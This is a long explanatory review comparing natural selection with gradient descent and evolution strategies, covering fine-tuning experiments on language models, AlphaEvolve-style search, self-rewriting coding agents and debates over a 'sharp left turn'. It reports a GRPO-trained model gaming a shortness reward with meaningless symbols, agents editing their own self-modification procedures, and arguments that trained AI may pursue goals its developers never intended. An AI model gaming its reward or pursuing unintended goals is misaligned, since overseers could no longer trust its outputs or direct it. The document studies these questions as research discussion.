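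In one test, a network with 7,489 parameters learned a sine curve. The average of many mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced, but individual runs were noisy. According to the formulas for the strict rule, each step moves a network of this size about 0.4σ downhill on average and about 61σ at random. Even if the gradient never changed, a single run would need more than 20,000 steps before its downhill progress exceeded its random wandering. With larger mutations, the match with gradient descent broke down, but networks could still learn until the mutations became larger still.

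*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model with strong selection and rare mutations. Its algorithm tries random changes of limited size and keeps the best. The paper proves that the best change approaches a gradient step as the number of trials goes to infinity, if the loss is smooth, the gradient isn't zero and the steps are very small.

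Real networks can't come close to that limit. With two parameters, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. With ten parameters, about one in 3,500 does, and with 100, about one in 10³¹. Yet the algorithm made good progress on a network of nearly 10,000 parameters with only 20 trials per step. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that this works because many different directions reduce the loss. Gradients from different small batches also point in different directions. With four examples per batch, the most common angle between them was about 80 degrees. So the algorithm's success doesn't depend on the theorem, and neither the algorithm nor ordinary training follows the exact gradient closely. In the biological model, the mutation that spreads is the one that happens to avoid dying out early, which may not be the best available.

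### Curvature, momentum and modern optimizers

Most current training uses more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the landscape's curvature, so it takes long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes fast. Momentum carries part of the previous steps into the next one. Adam, a widely used optimizer, uses momentum and also scales each parameter's step based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

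Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts all of these in one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the gradient. The metric M is a matrix that rescales it, the bias b includes momentum, and ξ is noise. In the Price equation, the covariance term becomes Mf, with the covariance matrix as M, and the term for differences between parents and offspring becomes b. Frank calls the law a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis. The law helps organise algorithms, but very different updates can fit it with a suitable choice of terms, so a shared fit is no evidence that two processes will behave alike.

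Frank compares G with Newton's matrix, but Newton's matrix comes from the landscape, while G comes from past mutation and selection. The hill in the beak example was round, so Newton's method would have reached the peak in one straight step, while the population took a long detour. Selection tends to reshape G toward the inverse curvature, because it removes variation fastest in the directions where the hill curves most sharply. But selection also makes G smaller, and new mutations restore variation in proportions that need not match the inverse curvature.

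Vanchurin uses G to define distance, so that distances count as shorter in directions with more variation. The bent path of the beaks is then the steepest way up. The derivation assumes that the population is spread as randomly as possible, given its average and its typical distance from that average. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because G defines the measure of distance that makes the spread even in every direction.

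His more useful suggestion is about which training algorithm selection most resembles. In his framework, this depends on how G is related to random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. If the two are unrelated, selection resembles stochastic gradient descent, while other relations would make it resemble Adam or similar methods. Nobody has measured these fluctuations, so the question is open.

Grimmer's derivation starts from births, deaths and mutations in an asexual population where fitness doesn't depend on the other organisms present. He follows one group of related organisms. Each generation, selection moves the group's average by its variance V times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation adds a fixed amount μ² to V. The equations work only while V is small, so he keeps it small by following a randomly chosen part of the group. Different parts have different averages, so the random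 choice adds noise. To a good approximation, the variance of the noise has to be

W = μ² − (change in V)

Suppose V is 0.0010 and mutation adds 0.0001 per generation. Keeping V steady then requires noise with a variance of 0.0001, and cutting V to 0.0008 requires 0.0003. V can never grow by more than 0.0001 in a generation, so biology limits how fast the learning rate can increase.

Gradient descent with this noise is a valid simulation of an evolving lineage, as long as its steps are small compared with the curvature. Many methods that multiply the gradient by a matrix, including approximations of Newton's method, are also valid. Adam needs modification, partly because it scales each step using the gradient at the current point, whereas a population's variance is set before it reaches that point.

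This is the closest formal link so far between selection and the optimizers that engineers use, but it doesn't cover ordinary training, which doesn't add the required noise. The shape of V also reflects the observer's choice of which organisms to follow, so it can't be used to infer how the whole population varies. A run of the modified Adam therefore describes one possible lineage. Describing the whole population takes many runs, weighted by how well each lineage reproduced.

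### Gradient descent as cumulative selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, makes a looser comparison that doesn't need matching equations. In his definition, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as recent ones. The system needs neither a population nor reproduction. His main example is a search for a 23-letter phrase. Guessing the whole phrase once a second would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter reduces this to about ten minutes.

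Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets all three conditions. Random batches make the parameters vary. Gradients shrink near a good solution, so good states last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. He considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that selective breeding is biased too.

The reply is only partly convincing. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce but not which mutations they carry, whereas a gradient determines the change itself. How long a state lasts is also a poor guide to its quality, because a network on a flat stretch of the loss landscape barely changes even if its loss is high. The argument is right that selection and training both build on partial success and so reach results that blind guessing never would, but this accumulation can happen at almost any speed.

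### Where the match fails

Selection and gradient descent stop matching when mutations are large, because a gradient gives the slope at one point and a large mutation lands some distance away. Such a mutation can cross a narrow dip in fitness that would stop a search taking tiny steps. Selection also acts after a mutation has shown its effect, whereas gradient descent keeps a step even if it overshoots and raises the loss. DNA changes in jumps, since there is nothing halfway between two letters. The continuous equations therefore suit traits that depend on many genes better than they suit a change in a single protein.

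In a finite population, drift adds noise. The average of N offspring typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√N standard deviations. In the beak example, selection at first moves the average length by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, so drift is equally strong only in a population of about 25. When the average is half a standard deviation from the peak, selection moves it by just 0.01, and drift is equally strong in a population of 10,000.

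Drift also differs from the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which comes from differences between training examples. If two parameters always respond to examples together, this noise moves them together, while the random mutations in the theorems move them independently. The noise also disappears if a network fits every training example perfectly, whereas drift continues at a fitness peak.

A population can split into species, and then one average no longer describes it. If some birds specialise in small seeds and others in large ones, the average beak may suit neither. A single training run has only one set of parameters, so it can't split this way.

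Recombination can help a population follow the gradient, but it also breaks up good combinations of genes, as it did in the rotifers. The Price equation includes this kind of loss in its term for differences between parents and offspring. The Lande equation leaves that term out. Gradient descent works on one set of parameters, so it has nothing to recombine.

When an organism's fitness depends on what others do, as with the enzyme-releasing microbes and the three kinds of male lizard, there may be no fixed function for selection to increase. A network that trains on fixed data has a fixed loss function, but programs that train by playing against each other can also cycle through the same strategies.

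The remaining difference is where the gradient comes from. Backpropagation calculates it exactly for each batch, in every direction at once. In a population, the only information about the gradient comes from births and deaths, and it covers only the ways in which members happen to differ.

### The same direction at different speeds

The theorems show that the average step has the same direction in both processes, but they don't determine its size. In Yudkowsky's terms, the gradient is the slope, while resources and efficiency affect the multiplier in front of it. A population with ten times the variance in every trait follows the same Lande equation but adapts ten times as fast. The equation also doesn't specify how long a step takes. A human generation lasts about 25 years, whereas a small network can take thousands of training steps in a minute.

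Two searches that start in the same place and follow the same equation can also end in different places. Suppose there were a second, lower peak near the beaks that are 5.8 standard deviations longer and 3.4 deeper. Gradient descent could go straight past it to the higher peak, while the population with correlated traits might settle at the lower one.

An animal's genome specifies a brain and the rules by which that brain learns, but not what the animal learns. That makes the genome more like the network design and training algorithm that engineers choose, and learning during a lifetime more like training. Vanchurin instead matches the genotype to a network's parameters, and an organism's traits to the activity of the network's neurons. The Lande equation is compatible with both comparisons, so it can't show that a trained network will resemble an evolved animal, in its goals or in anything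 else.

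## Computer experiments: evolutionary search against gradient descent

An evolution strategy can take the same average step as gradient descent, but it has to find the direction by trial and error. Since 2025, researchers have measured the resulting loss of efficiency on language models with billions of parameters. Others have kept the evolutionary cycle but let a language model propose the changes.

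### What a gradient costs without backpropagation

Most of these researchers use a version of the evolution strategy in which randomly changed copies of a model, often 30 of them, attempt the same problems. Each copy gets a weight that depends on how far its score is above or below the average. The program then averages the random changes using these weights and adds a multiple of the result to the original model.

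Most of a random change to a model's parameters is useless. In a model with d parameters, the change has a length of about √d (counting the typical change to one parameter as 1), and only about 1 unit of that lies along the gradient. Averaging the changes over N copies of the model preserves the useful movement and partly cancels the rest. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that the model still moves about √(d/N) times as far sideways as uphill. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 times as far, and it would take 7 billion copies to make the two distances equal.

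Sideways movement does no harm in directions where the landscape is flat. Suppose the score curves equally in r directions and is flat in all the others. The best step using N copies then gains about N/(N + r) times as much as the best step along the exact gradient. With 30 copies, this fraction is less than a 200-millionth if all 7 billion directions curve, and one-eleventh if only 300 do.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi and colleagues proved more generally that the slowdown depends on the "effective rank", roughly the number of directions in which the landscape curves strongly, not on the number of parameters. Measuring the effective rank of a large model takes too much computation, so they had to assume that it was low. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta provided indirect evidence for this in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness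 of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting all the model's parameters. Malladi and colleagues cite experiments that needed fewer than 200 combined parameters.

Even with r at 300, matching one exact gradient step takes 11 steps of 30 runs each, while backpropagation needs only a small multiple of one run. The gap should be narrower in reinforcement learning, where a model gets a single score for a whole answer. Backpropagation can't trace that score back through the answer, so the usual methods also rely on random trials. They sample several answers and use backpropagation to make the better ones more likely.

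### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to match the final scores of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on most of the Atari games they tried, though their method used 3 to 10 times as much data. The trials were easy to run in parallel, and with 1,440 workers the method solved a simulated humanoid task in under ten minutes. But the networks in such experiments had at most a few million parameters.

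Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task after pretraining, in which gradient descent trains it to predict large amounts of text. The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, allowing each the same number of attempts at training problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

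| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36 points on average, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, even though the reinforcement learning methods had the advantage of settings tuned separately for each model.

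Later comparisons were less one-sided. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a newer 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown. GRPO raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5%, and the evolution strategy reached 75.1% after 100 steps and 78.6% after 300. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics and gave both methods equal computation. GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 47.7% to 52.9%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 49.9%. The evolution strategy did slightly better when the model had 32 tries at each problem and needed only one correct answer (78.9% against 78.0%). GRPO tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, which helps on the first try but leaves less variety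 for the others.

Evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning at fine-tuning, but their large lead on Countdown seems to depend on the models and settings in that study.

Thirty copies are far fewer than the thousands earlier researchers used on much smaller networks. Liang, Song and colleagues argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that 30 are enough because a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step rose with the number of copies, then levelled off at about 30, once the sideways movement was too small to do much harm. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 0.035, but that of a 3-billion-parameter model by only 0.003. However, the larger model was already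 scoring about 0.9 out of 1, so it had less room to show a difference.

### Training from scratch

Much of the computation in an evolution strategy goes into giving every copy of the model its own random changes. A typical block of parameters is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, so each copy needs nearly 17 million random numbers for that block alone. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, a method that fills the table by multiplying one random column by one random row. This needs only 8,192 random numbers and makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut increases the random error in each step by only about 0.1% for a table of this size. They also tried each random change once instead of twice. Given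 equal time, this improved the results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

EGGROLL made it possible to train a small language model from random parameters without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation, but that run took about 180 times as many hours of computing. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much more computing is needed without gradients, because the two models had different designs and the backpropagation run used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of a faster optimizer such as Adam. The smallest populations did much worse, although they saw the same amount of text at each step.

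In fine-tuning, by contrast, EGGROLL often kept up with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, on the same hardware and in the same time. The model used the RWKV architecture, which suits evolution strategies because it leaves more memory for running copies in parallel. With transformers, which are more common, the two methods performed about equally well.

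Pretraining favours backpropagation because every word of the text provides an exact gradient. It also seems to make later searches much easier by moving the model to a place with, in Yudkowsky's terms, a much better slope. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model by making thousands of randomly changed copies, keeping the 50 best and choosing each answer by a vote among them. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy. A larger share of random changes helped in bigger models, and useful changes were extremely rare in small or untrained ones.

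Some of these gains may come from choosing and voting. When *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes on school mathematics problems, only about a fifth of the 20 best versions also did better on new problems. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model's parameters alone and added random numbers to the scores it uses to choose each word. This worked as well as changing the parameters, or better, on most reasoning tasks. The voting results are therefore weak evidence that better sets of parameters are common nearby. The evolution strategy produces a single model that improves without a vote, so choosing and voting don't explain its results.

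### Progress when every offspring is worse

Evolution strategies can also improve a model when nearly all of its altered copies score lower than it does, which has no close equivalent in natural selection. Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, some of the 30 copies scored higher than the original. Later, nearly every copy scored lower at every step, yet the original kept improving.

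Training can improve a model even when every randomly changed copy scores worse than the original. Random changes to billions of parameters all have almost the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. For example, if the original scores 80 and the copies score between 68 and 72, a small step toward the copies that scored 72 and away from those that scored 68 can raise the score above 80. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training was slower because the landscape is jagged at that scale, which obscures small real differences.

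When Dailey and colleagues kept only the best of the 30 changes instead of averaging them, and shrank it to the size of a normal step, the model still improved, but significantly less. An asexual population can't average or shrink its mutations. If every mutant were less fit than its parent, selection would remove them all and adaptation would stop. Sex recombines whole gene variants, so it couldn't shrink a mutation either. An evolution strategy is therefore closer to a noisy form of gradient descent than to evolution.

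It does have something like genetic drift, though. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions that barely affect the score, the parameters wander at random, and the distance they cover is about

α√(dT/N)

where α is the step size and T the number of steps. For their model, with about 4 billion parameters, 30 copies, 100 steps and an α of 0.00075, this gives 87. The measured distance was 87.3, while GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.0 and reached similar accuracy.

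Such wandering could damage other abilities. After Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But its ability to follow instructions improved with the evolution strategy and declined with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026) reported severe losses of other abilities. Ba and colleagues disagree. The evolution strategy also moved their models more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. Ba and colleagues suspect that the model in Abdi's study had overfitted a small training set. They also found that undoing the smallest weight changes, which were the majority, barely affected performance on the trained task.

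### Letting a language model propose the changes

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't have to make its changes at random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model edits computer programs and an automatic test decides which edits to keep. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
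2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a modified program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the best working programs to the database and returns to step 2.

The database also has to preserve variety, or copies of one early success could fill it. Some systems divide it into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Others use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

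*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found new mathematical constructions. Other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

A language model might find such programs just by trying many times, without any evolution. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents a similar open-source system, tests this by removing parts of the loop. In one version, the language model is given only the original prompt and starting program each time, so it cannot build on earlier attempts. Another version has a basic evolutionary loop without the system's special features. When the task was to pack 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the basic loop needed more than twice as many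 trials to match the full system.

The full system's advantage depended partly on combining ideas. Versions that showed the language model two or three other solutions as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve, while versions without this inspiration did not. This is a little like recombination, except that the language model can read the programs and choose what to combine. Using MAP-Elites to keep different kinds of programs also mattered, as did the pattern of exchange between islands.

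Better proposals also help. DeepEvolve, another system of this kind, searches the scientific literature before suggesting a change. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares it with the same system without the literature search. On a circle-packing problem with a starting score of 0.389, the best score was 2.981 with the literature search and 2.735 without it, and the best program appeared in the fourth generation instead of the tenth. On a problem of predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with the literature search and to 0.797 without it.

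In Yudkowsky's terms, these are gains in efficiency, because each trial achieves more. Running more trials adds resources, but this can stop helping. *CVEvolve* (2026) compares a system for writing image-processing programs with two others, which ran until they stopped improving, after 500 and 300 rounds. On data that none of the systems had used for selection, the other two had errors of 0.23 and 0.50, while CVEvolve's was 0.12. One likely reason is that CVEvolve's language model could inspect the data and test ideas within each round instead of following a fixed sequence of steps. The developers of the winning systems made these comparisons, and they may have known the best settings for their own systems better than those for their rivals'.

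CodeEvolve's tests don't show how much the language model contributes, since every version tested includes one. Replacing the model with random edits would probably ruin the search, because most random edits break a program. A language model has learned from human code what a working program looks like, so it can change several parts at once and keep them compatible. It can therefore cross a fitness valley that stops a population when two mutations are useful only together.

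### Agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve's loop improves whatever program a person gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to the program that makes the changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are extremely hard to find, so nobody has built a practical version, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

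The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents and discards those that don't qualify for the archive. Since an agent that is better at coding should also be better at editing its own code, improvements can feed back into the search. This is recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is incomplete because the agents can't change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive.

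Later systems loosened this restriction. Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and it has improved performance in more than one field, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how parents are selected by rating each agent on the promise of its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good parent, like the less fit *E. coli* strain that later overtook its rival. Unlike a bacterial population, a program can keep an agent that improves slowly at first for as long as its designers like.

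Improvement can stall even with a larger archive or an editable procedure. If each self-modification makes the next one only slightly easier, progress levels off, as it does with the self-improving compiler. Whether AI systems speed up AI research as a whole is a separate question, because research also depends on computing power, data and people.

### Has artificial evolution produced anything like a cell?

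In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky remarked that genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, had not reached anything like the "intertwined complexity" of a modern single-celled organism. Their products seemed to him more like individual chemicals. He took this as a hint that the step to cells may have been hard.

The products of artificial evolution are far more complicated now. A coding agent has many parts that must work together, and a language model trained by EGGROLL depends on the combined effect of all its parameters. But little of this organisation came from blind mutation and selection. Engineers designed the layout of EGGROLL's language model, and the search set only the parameter values. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with language models that have already learned to write software from human code. A bacterium also builds a complete copy of itself from simple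 chemicals, including the machinery that reads its instructions, whereas a self-rewriting agent copies only its code and runs on hardware that people built.

Yudkowsky's comparison with chemicals is therefore out of date for evolutionary search in general, but not clearly for search that starts from simple parts and has no language model to guide it. Researchers have no agreed scale for comparing a program with a cell. Counting parts would be misleading, because a long program can be mostly code that does nothing. It would be better to count how many parts depend on each other, and how many of those dependencies the search itself created. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes biology's endless production of new forms as something artificial life researchers still aim to reproduce.

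We also can't infer from these results why cells took as long as they did to evolve. The first cells evolved without a designed starting point, a language model, or an evaluator to score partly formed cells.

### Search with and without a designed score

Benchmarks are good evidence of how efficiently a search climbs a chosen landscape, because researchers can hold the problem fixed, change one part of the search and count trials. They cannot do this for most of the history of life. Benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how much slope landscapes usually have, because people tend to choose problems with a clear score and a reasonable chance of improvement.

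Choosing the score can be a large part of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results. A count of AlphaEvolve's trials leaves out this work. Nobody has to write an evaluator for natural selection, but testing an organism can take its whole lifetime.

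A designed score can also reward the wrong thing. When Qiu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to give short answers, it sometimes produced meaningless symbols, which scored well because they were short. This did not happen when they used the evolution strategy, though they tested only one such task. Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of their gains came from putting answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning.

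Most of these benchmarks also keep the problems and scoring fixed, so a search that does well on them may still perform poorly when its own success changes the task, as can happen in nature.

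## Arguments from human evolution to trained AI systems

Until recently, human evolution was the only known case of a search process producing general intelligence, so people who worry about AI often argue from it. They conclude that an AI system might suddenly become far more capable than its training would suggest, and that it might pursue goals its developers never intended. The two conclusions rest on different premises, and either could be right without the other. The equation that selection and gradient descent share supports neither, because it describes only the direction of small steps.

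### From human culture to a sudden jump in ability

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the sudden jump a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that natural selection shaped human ancestors to survive and reproduce, yet their descendants reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He compares training to natural selection and the trained model to a human. He concludes that training will eventually produce a system whose skills extend to fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that its abilities will then rise steeply. In his view, the system wouldn't need to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

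Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities jumped but attributes the jump to a peculiarity of evolution. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and humans overcame this by teaching their young.

Pope estimates how much this changed by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Each person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate is rough because one part in 10,000 is a guess and a generation of selection can shift thousands of genes at once. Even if the figure is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast as genes.

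AI training has no comparable loss, since a model's parameters retain what it learns throughout a training run. Developers start most new models from scratch, but each one uses far more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, perfectly reusing the work from all the earlier models would add only about 11%. Pope therefore argues that the cause of the human jump is absent from AI. To repeat the jump, developers would have to put a learner inside a slower search, give the learner about a billion times as much optimization as the search that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised. One method that researchers have tried for putting one learning process inside another used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer one. Later work removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

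Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that a factor of a billion is arbitrary. He argued that an inner learner only has to be better than the outer search at the things that matter. Pope replied that his conditions apply only to jumps with the same cause as the human one, not to every way AI could improve quickly.

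Pope himself says AI progress could also speed up if AI systems did AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump. Mowshowitz replies that both closely resemble what human culture did, since people worked out how to teach each other and created better teaching material. He adds that many fast copies of a human-level researcher might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He may be right, but that argument depends on how AI research works, and human evolution adds no support to it.

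### Is the human jump evidence at all?

Soares thinks that powerful searches have a general tendency to produce sudden jumps, and that the human jump is evidence of it. Pope answers that culture would have produced the human jump whether or not such a tendency exists, so the jump doesn't make the tendency more probable.

Suppose someone initially assigns a 50% probability to a general tendency and thinks it would make a human jump certain. If culture alone would also have made the jump certain, learning that the human jump occurred leaves the probability of a general tendency at 50%. If culture alone had a 90% chance of producing the jump, the probability rises to 53%, and if it had a 50% chance, to 67%.

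Mowshowitz points out that if civilisation had developed through millions of years of slow, steady progress, everyone would count that as evidence against a sudden jump in AI. The jump that did happen must then be some evidence for one. Pope considers such a slow history almost impossible. These positions are compatible, because observing something that was nearly certain to happen is only very weak evidence. Calling the human jump "no evidence" is therefore too strong, but it is weak evidence if Pope's explanation is nearly complete.

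There is reason to doubt that it is. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, another reply to his essay, says part of the essay is misleading about evolutionary history. Other animals also learn from each other. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching adults, and many songbirds learn their local song. Stone hand axes kept much the same form for over a million years. If their makers learned the skill from one another, passing on knowledge wasn't enough to make knowledge grow quickly.

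The accuracy of copying may have been the missing factor in the human jump. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how long skills survive. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten attempts on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. Small improvements in memory or language could therefore have greatly increased the knowledge a group kept. If so, the human jump had a more general cause than Pope allows, because a small gain in reliability could have a similar effect in other systems that build on their own work.

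Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, makes a related criticism in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Pope's argument is mostly about how much information people can pass on, and language models match humans on that. But mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thought the AI models available in early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree. He expected a later method to add this ability, probably over a couple of years rather than in a single training run.

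### Was evolution selecting for the abilities that jumped?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had given a different explanation in 2018, which Ngo quotes. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at science or technology, so selection hardly acted on those abilities. Simple changes to the chimpanzee brain might have improved those abilities enormously. Evolution improves fitness gradually, but abilities it isn't selecting for can change very quickly. But developers constantly try to make AI more useful, so they should find such improvements as they become available, and usefulness should rise smoothly.

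This fits Soares's own examples. He points out that humans with machines far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. Selection never favoured any of these in human ancestors.

Ngo's doubts are mostly about the developers. He very roughly estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, but only a 30% chance that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful improvements to AI. Researchers have overlooked a powerful idea before, largely dismissing neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Overlooking an idea for longer could also make its eventual effect larger, because developers would then apply it with much more computing power.

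Developers also can't always train directly for the skills they want, so they may train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that more useful skills follow. Some of those skills could then appear suddenly, for the reason Christiano gave about evolution. His argument is a good reason to expect smoother progress on whatever developers measure and reward, but a weaker reason to expect it in abilities that nobody is testing.

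### Agents that keep what they learn

Pope compares an animal's lifetime to a training run. But an AI system can also learn during use, and this learning is more like an animal's. During a long task, a model may work out how a company's software is organised or why a test keeps failing. Unless someone saves that information, it is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts with the same parameters. Many copies of the model may each learn the same thing and lose it.

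Many AI agents in 2026 save notes, code and lists of past mistakes, and consult them in later sessions. These records preserve what an agent learns in a session, roughly as culture preserved what people learned in a lifetime, and they can be copied exactly to a million other agents. So Pope's claim that AI has no equivalent of the human bottleneck is right about training but not about use.

There is much less learning to recover in AI systems, though. If a company spent ten times as much computing on running its models as on training them, memory could recover the learning from at most about ten times the computing used in training, not a billion times. Copies of a model also learn many of the same things, and developers already train new models partly on records of how people use the old ones. Memory could make agents considerably better without causing anything like the human jump.

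Byrnes considers learning from notes far more limited than updating a model's parameters. A student who reads a textbook changes the connections in their brain, whereas an agent that reads its notes leaves its parameters unchanged and has to read the notes again next time. A system that updated its parameters during use would be a closer match to a human, who learns throughout life.

However a system stores what it learns, it needs a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Pope describes one way, in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on those and tries again. This can continue as long as the judge's scores reflect real quality. In chess, the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, a program can check each step of a proof. Since Byrnes wrote his review, AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures, with computer-checked proofs in several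 cases. Military strategies and business plans have no comparable judge. If an agent can't recognise the mistakes in its notes, it will build on those too.

Reasoning models make training a little more like evolution. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning for a single score, much as an animal learns many things and then either reproduces or doesn't. But thousands of steps per score is still far fewer than the billion in an animal's lifetime, and the model gets its score within minutes or hours.

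### From contraception to unintended goals

The second inference is about what an AI system would want, however quickly it became capable. Yudkowsky and Soares made it central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured whatever led human ancestors to reproduce, yet people use contraception. Training likewise favours whatever scores well, so a trained system may end up wanting something other than what its developers intended.

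The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how this could happen. Squirrels needed to survive the winter long before any squirrel could plan for one, so selection favoured an urge to bury nuts, which required no understanding of winter or reproduction. Humans got a taste for sugar in the same way, because genes could link a pleasant taste to sugar much more easily than to the idea of nutrition. Sweet food was usually good for people when it meant ripe fruit, but people can now make sweets that provide little nutrition.

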